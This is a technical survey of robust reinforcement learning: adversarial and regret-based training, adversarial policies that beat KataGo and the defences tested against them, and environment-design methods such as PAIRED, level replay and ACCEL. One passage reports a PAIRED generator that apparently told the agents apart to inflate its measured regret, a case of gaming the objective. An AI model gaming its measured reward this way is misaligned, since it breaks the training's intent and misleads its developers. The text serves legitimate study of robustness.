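Training against several adversaries helped greatly on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. Domain randomisation was best on two tasks and worst on HalfCheetah, where the policy learned to do well at low friction at the expense of the rest of the range. That weakness would be expected from optimising average performance. But the policy did poorly even on the range it was trained on, so Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the result partly to the difficulty of the optimisation. With a different friction range, domain randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

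On Hopper, performance peaked at about three adversaries, possibly because each adversary gets less training when the total amount of experience is fixed. Vinitsky and colleagues leave open whether populations work by approximating the equilibrium mixture or just by making it more likely that one adversary is strong.

### Robustness from random actions

A policy can gain some robustness without training against an adversary. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the ordinary reward, so the policy keeps using several ways of doing a task. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* with a robot that pushes a puck to a goal. A standard policy always takes the same route and nearly always hits an obstacle that appears only at test time. The maximum-entropy policy uses many routes, some of which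 avoid the obstacle.

They also prove a bound. Let $J(\pi;p,r)$ be the expected total reward plus the entropy bonus under dynamics $p$, for a task of $T$ steps with positive rewards. Then, for a certain set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)$ of altered dynamics,

$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big),\qquad \bar r=\tfrac1T\log r+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a].$$

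Training on $\bar r$ raises a lower bound on the worst case for $r$. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily, and the last term, the entropy of the next state, rewards the policy for going where the dynamics are already random.

The bound guarantees less than a robust Markov decision process does. It applies to the original reward $r$ only if the developer trains on the pessimistic reward $\bar r$, and computing $\bar r$ may require knowledge of the dynamics. The worst case on the left side of the bound still includes the entropy bonus, so the bound does not give a minimum for reward alone. The set of covered dynamics also depends on the policy, whereas the developer chooses the set in advance in the robust recursion. Eysenbach and Levine add that the effect appears only when the entropy bonus is relatively large.

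### Simulators that the policy exploits

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) observe in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that robust methods often require a known uncertainty set, and that none is available when a program learns the dynamics from data. A learned simulator can be accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, and a policy that trains inside it will tend to find that transition and use it repeatedly.

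Their approach makes the simulator robust to policies instead of making the policy robust to dynamics. If $M$ is the real environment and $\widehat M$ the simulator, the objective is

$$\min_{\widehat M}\max_{\pi}\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\widehat M)\big|,$$

where $V_\pi$ is the return of policy $\pi$. The adversary is now a policy that looks for the largest disagreement between simulation and reality. If the largest disagreement is $\varepsilon$, no policy's simulated return overstates its real return by more than $\varepsilon$, and the policy that is best in the simulator earns within $2\varepsilon$ of the best real return.

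This guarantee holds even without a set of dynamics that contains the true one, provided the search over policies finds the largest disagreement. An incomplete search gives an estimate of $\varepsilon$ that is too low. Dann and colleagues make the search more manageable by proving it equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward measures the simulator's error at each step. In their continuous-control experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for policies, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best achievable performance in the real environment.

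## Go programs trained against their own exploiters

In robot control, the developer chooses which disturbances to plan against and may leave out the one that matters. In Go, a board game where one player wins and the other loses, the rules determine the uncertainty set, which is every opponent who makes legal moves. A worst-case guarantee therefore covers everything that can happen in a game. The best Go programs also play better on average than any human, so Go looks like a favourable setting for worst-case training.

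### Exploitability

Let $W(\sigma,\pi)$ be the share of games that an opponent $\sigma$ wins against policy $\pi$ when each plays both colours equally often. A copy of $\pi$ wins half its games against $\pi$, so no policy can keep $W$ below one half for every opponent. An equilibrium policy, which exists by the minimax theorem, keeps $W$ to at most one half for every opponent. This guarantee is an average over colours. White usually gets a bonus that includes half a point, which rules out draws, so one colour can always win with perfect play. An equilibrium policy always wins with that colour but may lose every game with the other.

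Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define a policy's exploitability as the amount by which a best response to it beats the minimax value of the game. In terms of win rates, this is

$$E(\pi)=\max_\sigma W(\sigma,\pi)-\tfrac12.$$

Exploitability is 0 for an equilibrium policy and 0.5 for a policy that some opponent always beats. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, so nobody can compute the highest win rate any opponent could achieve against a policy, but the win rate of any particular opponent gives a lower bound. If an opponent wins 97% of its games, exploitability is at least 0.47. A win rate below one half doesn't improve the bound, because a copy of the policy would win half its games. Such a win rate can still reveal a weakness if the opponent is otherwise a poor player.

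### Self-play as approximate minimax training

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates the chance of winning and the probabilities for the next move. A tree search uses both to look ahead, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. Training adjusts the network to imitate the moves the search ranked highly and to predict who won. The better network then improves the search, and the cycle repeats.

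In ideal self-play, training settles only when no other policy beats the current one more than half the time, which is the condition for zero exploitability. Real training can fall short of this in two ways.

Training a program against its own exploiters may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best reply to its current policy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and at every stage some opponent beats it every time. The average of its past policies approaches the equilibrium of one third each, and some idealised forms of self-play provably converge because they respond to an opponent's average past play. *GARIP* (2026) tests a method that uses a running average as a moving reference during self-play. The method helped in games where plain self-play cycles, but plain self-play was the hardest to exploit in a game without cycles. Other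 researchers had argued that games like Go become less cyclic as players improve, which would make this problem minor for a program as strong as KataGo.

Self-play also tests a policy only in positions that the policy and its copies reach. If the network misjudges a kind of position that rarely comes up in self-play, training does little to correct the mistake. An opponent can then steer nearly every game into such a position.

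In small games with known solutions, researchers can check whether a strong program plays perfectly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu used self-play and tree search to train programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game of removing squares from a grid. The programs played strongly but not always optimally in either game. Adding training targets from a perfect player helped a great deal, producing perfect full-game play on one Chomp board but not in Connect Four.

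### An adversary that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained a second network against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary began with random weights and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires running the network on any position, but not reading its weights. The adversary first faced weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions that searched more.

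The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules in use. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a different adversary, which exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge whether certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones are safe.

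This second adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often did not fall until one move before it lost the group.

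The adversary beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. A rating on a single scale of strength cannot represent this cycle.

Handicaps show how far apart average and worst-case strength are. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to exploit the weakness without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. In ordinary play, the human receives the handicap. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. In the deciding game he had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

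### Three defences

Soon, a small fraction of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. The next table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each program. The last column compares each adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the program's. All the adversaries searched with 600 visits per move.

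| Program | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute relative to program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023, attack positions added | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023, attack positions added | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024, attack positions added | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo May 2024, attack positions added | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
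| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Adding attack positions to self-play gave complete protection against the original adversary, but new adversaries exploited variations on the same ring-shaped weakness. The adversary that won 91% of games at 512 visits exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recovering. The defence still made attacks require more compute. The adversary for the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary, and won less often.

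For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the defender with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the improved defender. With a moderate amount of search, each defender soon beat the adversary from its own training more than 95% of the time. Defenders also generally beat all earlier adversaries, so they were not simply losing old defences as they learned new ones. But the adversary trained against the final defender won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

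Tseng and colleagues also attacked the final defender with an adversary that started from an early checkpoint, before it had learned the ring-shaped attack. The adversary still learned a version of that attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence was effective against this adversary when the program could search more.

The reason for the gap is simple to state. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of adversaries used in training and $\Sigma$ is the set of all opponents, then

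$$\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma}W(\sigma,\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\sigma\in\mathcal{A}}W(\sigma,\pi).$$

Exploitability depends on the left-hand side. Training lowers the right-hand side, but even reducing it to a few per cent does not bound the left unless the defence generalises to opponents outside $\mathcal{A}$. In Go, it generalised poorly even between attacks that look nearly the same to a person. Defences also generalised poorly in simulated robots trained against a single adversary.

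Adversarial training also weakened the defender in ordinary games. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. In principle, a Go program can be robust without losing ordinary strength, because an equilibrium policy does not lose to strong opponents or to strange ones. But this defender had not reached equilibrium, and Tseng and colleagues had deliberately accepted some loss of ordinary strength by using more adversarial games than KataGo's own training does.

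The third defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues used only self-play to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits. It had never trained on attack positions, and the original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. An adversary trained further against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 visits. That adversary's total compute was more than four times the transformer's, but most of it went into the original attack. The additional training took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

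Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though a deeper transformer might still do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a hybrid of the two architectures cut an existing adversary's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, that adversary was designed for other networks, and the other defences had also done well against existing adversaries before new ones beat them.

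### How much the attacks prove

All but one of the win rates in the table are above one half, so exploitability is above zero in those cases. The exception, 42% against the final defender at 65,536 visits, is not enough by itself to establish this, but it still points to a failure of what Tseng and colleagues call human robustness. A program is not human robust if an ordinary competent player, taking over at the right moment, would consistently avoid the mistake that loses the game. None of the defended programs met this standard, since amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time.

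Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this quantity, because a better attack may need less compute. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict on equilibrium, this measure allows for partial success. A defence that made every attack require an impractical amount of compute would be useful even if the policy remained exploitable in theory. The obstacle was finding attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. All of these experiments hold the program fixed while the adversary learns, and a program that kept updating in response to attacks would be harder to exploit in this way.

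Both groups of researchers suggest training against a population of opponents. One method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of earlier policies and adds it to the pool. With exact best responses, PSRO reaches an equilibrium in any finite game, because eventually no new policy improves on the mixture. But neural networks find only approximate best responses, and Go has too many strategies to exhaust. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares PSRO and a similar league method with single-player training in a fighting game. Policies from the population methods were generally harder to exploit, but a trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one. People could also beat these policies fairly consistently with simple tactics.

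Head-to-head results can hide differences in how well agents perform against an opponent trained to beat them. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that closely matched agents were 28 points apart against such an opponent, although the result comes from one training run per defence.

KataGo has since moved towards transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, later adopted KataGo's strongest transformer network and reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues defeated was trained with less than 2% of the compute used for KataGo's May 2024 network, so its failure is weak evidence about KataGo's new transformers. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt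 to train a new adversary against them, and their worst-case strength is unknown.

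## PAIRED: training in mazes designed to maximise regret

A program that learns to find its way through mazes has no opponent that improves as it does, unlike a Go program trained by self-play, so its developer has to supply the levels. Writing these by hand takes a lot of work and tends to miss cases. Dennis and colleagues proposed that the developer supply only an environment with free parameters, such as wall positions, and let an algorithm set them during training to suit the current policy. They named this problem unsupervised environment design. The free parameters define the uncertainty set $\Theta$, and each complete setting of them is one level.

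In the main example, each maze has 13 by 13 squares inside a border wall. A neural network called the generator places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. The agent sees only a patch of 5 by 5 squares. If it reaches the goal at step $M$ of the $T$ allowed, its reward is $1-0.9M/T$; otherwise its reward is 0.

### Why a worst-case generator builds unsolvable mazes

Under maximin, the generator's reward is the negative of the agent's return. The generator can maximise this reward by walling off the goal, which holds any agent to 0, the lowest possible return. The agent then earns the same whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Generators trained this way did build mazes with unreachable goals.

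The same thing happened to a simulated one-legged robot. Dennis and colleagues let an adversary apply torques to the robot's joints and raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal strength over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the worst-case adversary kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training.

A generator trained to maximise regret is not rewarded for building unsolvable mazes. The best achievable return in such a maze is 0, so every policy has zero regret, the lowest possible value. Regret is positive only in solvable mazes where the agent does worse than it could have.

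The generator also gets more reward from easy mazes than from hard ones when the agent fails both. With a limit of 250 steps, the best return is 0.964 in a maze that takes 10 steps and 0.784 in one that takes 60, so an agent that fails both has more regret in the short maze. Once the agent learns to solve short mazes, the generator has to build longer ones to get any reward, which creates a curriculum of increasingly difficult mazes.

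### Three networks

Exact regret requires the best achievable return on each level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), estimates it with a second agent. The protagonist is the policy that the developer wants to train. The antagonist is another policy that learns alongside it. Each round of training goes as follows:

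1. The generator builds a level $\theta$.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times, separately.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist learn to raise the estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

If each agent plays $m$ times, with returns $A_1,\dots,A_m$ for the antagonist and $P_1,\dots,P_m$ for the protagonist, the estimate is

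$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}_\theta=\max_i A_i-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m P_i.$$

For example, if the antagonist scores 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0, and the protagonist scores 0, 0, 0.8 and 0, the estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, or 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best run made the estimate less noisy. Using the best run is sound in a maze without chance events, because some policy can repeat that run every time. If a level involves chance, one lucky run can exceed the average return of every possible policy, which can make the estimate too high.

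In a variant, both agents learn from the ordinary reward and only the generator learns from regret. This variant was better at learning to solve long mazes, but the transfer results reported below come from agents trained on regret.

### The equilibrium argument

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if the three strategies form a Nash equilibrium and the generator and antagonist are jointly optimal. Jointly optimal means that those two could not raise regret even by changing their strategies together.

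The proof treats the generator and antagonist as a single player that chooses both a level and a policy for that level. This player gains $U_\theta(\pi^A)-U_\theta(\pi^P)$, where $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's policy and $\pi^P$ the protagonist's, and the protagonist loses the same amount. On any level, the player gains most when $\pi^A$ is optimal, which makes the difference equal to true regret. The minimax theorem for two-player games then gives the result.

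Without joint optimality, the paper proves only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. That may mean little. Suppose the generator always builds an empty room, and both agents cross it perfectly but would fail in any maze. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can improve in the empty room, and the generator gains nothing by building a maze, where both agents would fail and the difference between their scores would still be zero. The generator and antagonist could gain only by changing strategy together, with the generator building a maze and the antagonist learning to solve it.

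Joint optimality is a strong condition. The protagonist can always copy the antagonist and bring the expected difference in their returns to zero, so this difference cannot be positive at equilibrium. If the generator and antagonist are also jointly optimal, true regret must be zero on every level. An antagonist that does not know which level it will face can therefore be jointly optimal with the generator at equilibrium only if one policy is optimal on every level. Otherwise it would have to fit its policy to each level in advance, like the oracle in the minimax-Bayes approach.

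### When minimax regret guarantees success

Developers have a practical reason to want a minimax regret policy. Under the success theorem described earlier, such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided two conditions hold. Some single policy must be able to succeed on all those levels, and the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure, $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$, must be wider than the spread of returns within either group.

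Suppose the reward is 0.8 to 1.0 for success and 0 to 0.1 for failure. The gap between the two ranges is 0.7, which is larger than the spread within either (0.2 and 0.1), so the condition on rewards holds. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret of at most 0.2 on solvable levels and 0.1 on unsolvable ones. A policy that fails on even one solvable level has regret of at least 0.7 there. The policy with the smallest maximum regret therefore succeeds on every solvable level.

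Whether a single policy can succeed on every solvable level depends on what the agent can observe. If the agent can tell levels apart before it commits itself, such a policy exists in principle, because the agent can do whatever works on each level. But suppose two levels look identical, the goal is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and each door locks behind the agent. Every policy then fails at least half the time on one of them. Some regret is unavoidable, and the theorem no longer applies, even to other levels where success is easy. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result by stating that an agent at equilibrium could solve all solvable environments, but it omits the condition that a single policy can succeed on all of them.

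The reward in Dennis and colleagues' mazes violates the condition on rewards. Reaching the goal gives a return between 0.1 and nearly 1.0, and failing gives 0, so success returns vary by about 0.9, but the lowest is only 0.1 above failure. A policy that solves every maze but takes 240 steps in one that needs only 10 has a regret of 0.828. A policy that is optimal everywhere except in a 60-step maze, where it fails, has a regret of 0.784. Minimax regret therefore ranks the policy that fails above the one that always succeeds. A flatter reward for reaching the goal would restore the condition, but it would also weaken the generator's incentive to produce easy mazes.

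Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels in which maximising average return fails to select a policy that always succeeds. Success on a level gives a return of 75 to 100. A safe policy gets 75 on every level. Each of five risky policies gets 100 on four levels and 0 on the other, and each fails on a different level. The risky policies' returns on any one level average 80, so whatever the distribution of levels, at least one of them has a higher average return than the safe policy. Minimax regret selects the safe policy because its maximum regret is 25, while each risky policy's is 100.

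That choice assumes the agent must commit to one of the six policies. If it may randomise, it can choose among the five risky policies with equal probability. Its expected return is then 80 on every level, so its regret is 20. An agent minimising its maximum regret would choose this over the safe policy, even though randomising this way fails one time in five on every level. The theorem therefore protects against failure only if each policy reliably succeeds or reliably fails on a given level. In the numerical example with a gap of 0.7, a randomised policy could fail on up to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of its runs on a solvable level without exceeding a regret of 0.2. This exception matters in practice because neural network policies are usually random to some degree during training.

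### When the antagonist is weak

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, PAIRED minimises an estimate. Ignoring noise, the protagonist's true regret is the measured difference plus the antagonist's own regret:

$$U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi^P)=\big[U_\theta(\pi^A)-U_\theta(\pi^P)\big]+\big[U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi^A)\big],$$

where $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for level $\theta$. Suppose the best achievable return is 1.0, the antagonist earns 0.4 and the protagonist earns 0.3. Measured regret is 0.1, but true regret is 0.7. If both agents fail a solvable maze and earn 0, measured regret is zero and true regret is 1.0. To the generator, that maze is worth no more than one with no route to the goal.

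Progress therefore depends on the antagonist. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to web pages, notes that if the antagonist stops improving, the generator can no longer train the protagonist. PAIRED can also struggle at the start of training. In one version of the maze task, the generator chose what to put in each square, one by one. The longest routes that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps in this version, compared with about 15 in the standard one. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, which give it no regret to learn from.

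They also tried to strengthen the benchmark by comparing the protagonist with the best agent in a population, or by using whichever of two agents was doing better as the antagonist. Both changes made results worse, possibly because the generator can't coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing.

Close coordination between the generator and the antagonist can also go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, includes one from an unsuccessful robotics version of PAIRED. The generator could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an episode. It appeared to tell the two agents apart, making the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. This widened the measured difference in their returns without teaching the protagonist anything useful. The difference no longer measured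 regret, because the two agents were not facing the same level. The researchers never fully established how the generator distinguished the agents, though the states they visited may have differed enough to identify them. In the published robot experiment, the generator saw only the time step and applied the same torques to both agents, which rules this out.

### Transfer to unfamiliar mazes

Dennis and colleagues tested agents on hand-designed mazes that the agents had not seen in training. They trained five agents with each method and gave each agent 10 attempts per maze. In a spiral labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against a worst-case generator and 0% for agents trained with domain randomisation. In a branching maze with dead ends, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and agents trained with the other two methods never succeeded.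 On the one-legged robot, PAIRED agents were also more robust to changes in mass and friction than agents from uncapped worst-case training.

The comparison with worst-case training supports using regret, since both generators had the same architecture and the same 50 blocks. The comparison with domain randomisation was less fair because the random mazes had only 25 blocks, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports. When both methods had 50, domain randomisation did better than PAIRED, because random mazes with that many blocks are complex enough to train on.

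The next table gives average returns from their own tests, for which every method had 25 blocks. The last row comes from a car-racing task with replicas of 20 Formula One circuits, in which finishing a lap earns 1,000 minus a small deduction for time. The last two columns show replay methods, which the next part explains.

| Test | Domain randomisation | Worst-case generator | PAIRED | Level replay | Robust level replay |
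|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Branching maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average of eight mazes | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average of 20 racing circuits | 341 | not reported | 19 | 408 | 534 |

PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation overall and very badly on racing, where the generator settled on simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. The protagonist eventually could not drive even the easy tracks of the original game.

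Some of this may be due to tuning. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that PAIRED is competitive with other methods if the developer carefully tunes the entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for varied choices. Dennis and colleagues used a bonus of 0.1 for their transfer results. Jiang and colleagues tried values only up to 0.01 in their maze experiments and settled on zero. But when a method's results depend this much on one setting, a developer has little assurance that training has come close to the equilibrium in the theorem.

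### Replaying levels instead of designing them

A simpler approach is to generate levels at random and practise the useful ones again. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) does this by storing past levels. Before each episode, the algorithm decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay a stored one. After the episode, it scores the level by how much the agent might still learn there. The original score was the average size of the errors in the agent's predictions of its own return. Later versions use estimates of regret.

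A stored level's chance of replay depends on its score and on how long ago the agent last played it:

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)P_S+\rho P_C.$$

Here $P_S$ favours high scores, with weights $(1/\text{rank})^{1/\beta}$, and $P_C$ is proportional to the number of episodes since the level was last played. $P_C$ is included because scores go out of date as the policy changes. In the later maze experiments both $\rho$ and $\beta$ were 0.3. Suppose the memory holds three levels, ranked first, second and third, which the agent last played 1, 3 and 6 episodes ago. The scores alone would give them replay probabilities of about 89%, 9% and 2%. Including $P_C$ changes these to about 65%, 15% and 20%, so the agent will replay the third level more often than the second.

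The original method improved results on unseen levels in 10 of 16 video games, but it came with no robustness guarantee. It also trained the agent on new random levels as well as replayed ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues analysed this mixture as a game with two teachers. With probability $p$, the agent trains on a level from a teacher that maximises regret, and otherwise on a random level. If returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, then at a Nash equilibrium the agent's largest regret exceeds the minimum possible by at most

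$$2(B^+-B^-)(1-p).$$

With returns between 0 and 1 and $p=0.5$, this bound is 1, so it rules out nothing. At $p=0.95$ it is 0.1. Including random levels can raise the agent's largest regret, because the agent may give up performance on a few difficult levels to gain slightly on many ordinary ones. In one example the paper constructs, with $p=0.5$, the agent's largest regret at equilibrium is almost 0.75, although 0.5 is achievable.

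Robust prioritised level replay fixes this by training the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays each new random level once so that the algorithm can score it, but it doesn't learn from that attempt. All training then comes from the regret-maximising teacher, and the excess in the bound falls to zero. On the racing circuits, the robust version scored 534 and the original scored 408, even though the robust version learned from half as much data over the same number of episodes.

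This theorem assumes that training has reached a Nash equilibrium and that the teacher selects the levels with the highest true regret in the whole uncertainty set. The algorithm in the maze experiments did not fully meet the second assumption. It stored at most 4,000 levels, ranked them by estimated regret, and sampled from them instead of always choosing the highest-ranked. It could replay only levels that the random generator had produced. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues state that they have no proof that training converges to an equilibrium.

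### Editing stored levels

Random generation becomes less effective as levels get larger, because a smaller share of them are useful. Parker-Holder and colleagues' method, Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), edits levels that have already proved useful. After the agent trains on a replayed level, the algorithm makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a block. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the algorithm stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. In the maze experiments, training began with empty rooms, and repeated edits produced complicated mazes.

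ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. One extra block can violate this assumption by cutting off the goal, which reduces regret to zero. A good regret estimate would lead the algorithm to discard such a level, so the main effect is wasted search. ACCEL has the same equilibrium guarantee as robust level replay, under the same assumptions about convergence and exact regret.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any they had trained on. ACCEL agents solved 53% of them and agents trained with robust level replay solved 25%, while the other methods failed. On very rough terrain, a simulated two-legged walker succeeded 12% of the time when trained with ACCEL and 1% with robust level replay. ACCEL did much better than earlier methods on both tests, but its agents were still far from solving every solvable level.

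How much these methods help depends on how many random levels are worth training on. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) combined random mazes with random instructions. Most combinations were impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a maze without doors. Agents trained by domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems. Those trained by robust level replay and ACCEL did far better, and ACCEL was stronger on the hardest problems.

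Selection and editing can also fail to find enough difficult levels. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to the mazes. Only a small share of random mazes require the agent to fetch the key. As the mazes grew from 13 to 21 squares across, replay and editing fell well behind a new kind of learned generator, which builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it. Such a generator can receive a reward for each part, whereas PAIRED's receives one only after both agents have played the finished maze. Training with the new generator took about four times as long as with the replay methods.

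## T-mazes and hidden levers: what exact minimax regret leaves unprotected

PAIRED and level replay fell short partly because they only estimate regret. Beukman and colleagues computed regret exactly in several small tasks, and training still neglected most of the levels. This happens when the agent cannot see which level it is in, because the levels with the highest regret may then be ones where it has nothing left to learn.

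### Two T-mazes

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a junction. Suppose there are two, one with the goal on the left and one with the goal on the right, and the agent cannot see the goal. Reaching it earns 1 and turning the wrong way earns −1. If the agent turns left with probability $q$, its regret is $2(1-q)$ when the goal is on the left and $2q$ when it is on the right. The worst-case regret is the larger of these two values, and no amount of training can lower it below 1, which it reaches at $q=1/2$.

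Regret of this kind is called irreducible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives an exact definition for levels drawn from a distribution $\Lambda$. If $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ is a policy's average return and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ its average regret, then

$$G(\pi;\Lambda)=\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda)\Big]+\min_{\pi'}G(\pi';\Lambda).$$

The bracketed term is what the policy could still gain by learning. The last term is the irreducible regret, which depends on the mixture of levels. When both T-mazes are equally common, an agent that flips a coin has a bracketed term of 0 and an irreducible regret of 1. If only the left-hand maze came up, the irreducible regret would be 0, because always turning left would be perfect.

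In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret can never exceed 0.9, even for an agent that walks into a wall until time runs out. If ordinary mazes are added to the T-mazes, the T-mazes still hold the smallest achievable worst-case regret at 1.0, so any policy that flips a coin at the junction satisfies minimax regret, whatever it does in the ordinary mazes. Minimax regret therefore ranks two such policies equally even if one solves every ordinary maze and the other solves none, which is the weakness that Milnor's stronger dominance condition exposes.

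The adversary makes this worse because it earns 1.0 by choosing a T-maze and at most 0.9 by choosing anything else. At equilibrium it picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze, so the agent gets no practice in the mazes where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It does harm only if the agent can tell ordinary mazes from T-mazes, since otherwise it could not behave differently in the two.

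Maximising average return does not have this flaw. If every level has some chance of appearing, a policy with the highest possible average return must do as well as it can in the ordinary mazes, because doing well there does not lower its return at the junction.

### Sixty-four levers

The lever game shows how little the bound can guarantee. The agent chooses one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On visible levels, the agent sees which lever is correct and gets a reward of 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On hidden levels, it does not see which lever is correct, and the rewards are 10 and −10.

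If the agent pulls lever $i$ with probability $p_i$ when the answer is hidden, its regret on the level where $i$ is correct is $20(1-p_i)$. The largest of these is smallest when the agent guesses uniformly, which gives

$$20\times\tfrac{63}{64}\approx19.7.$$

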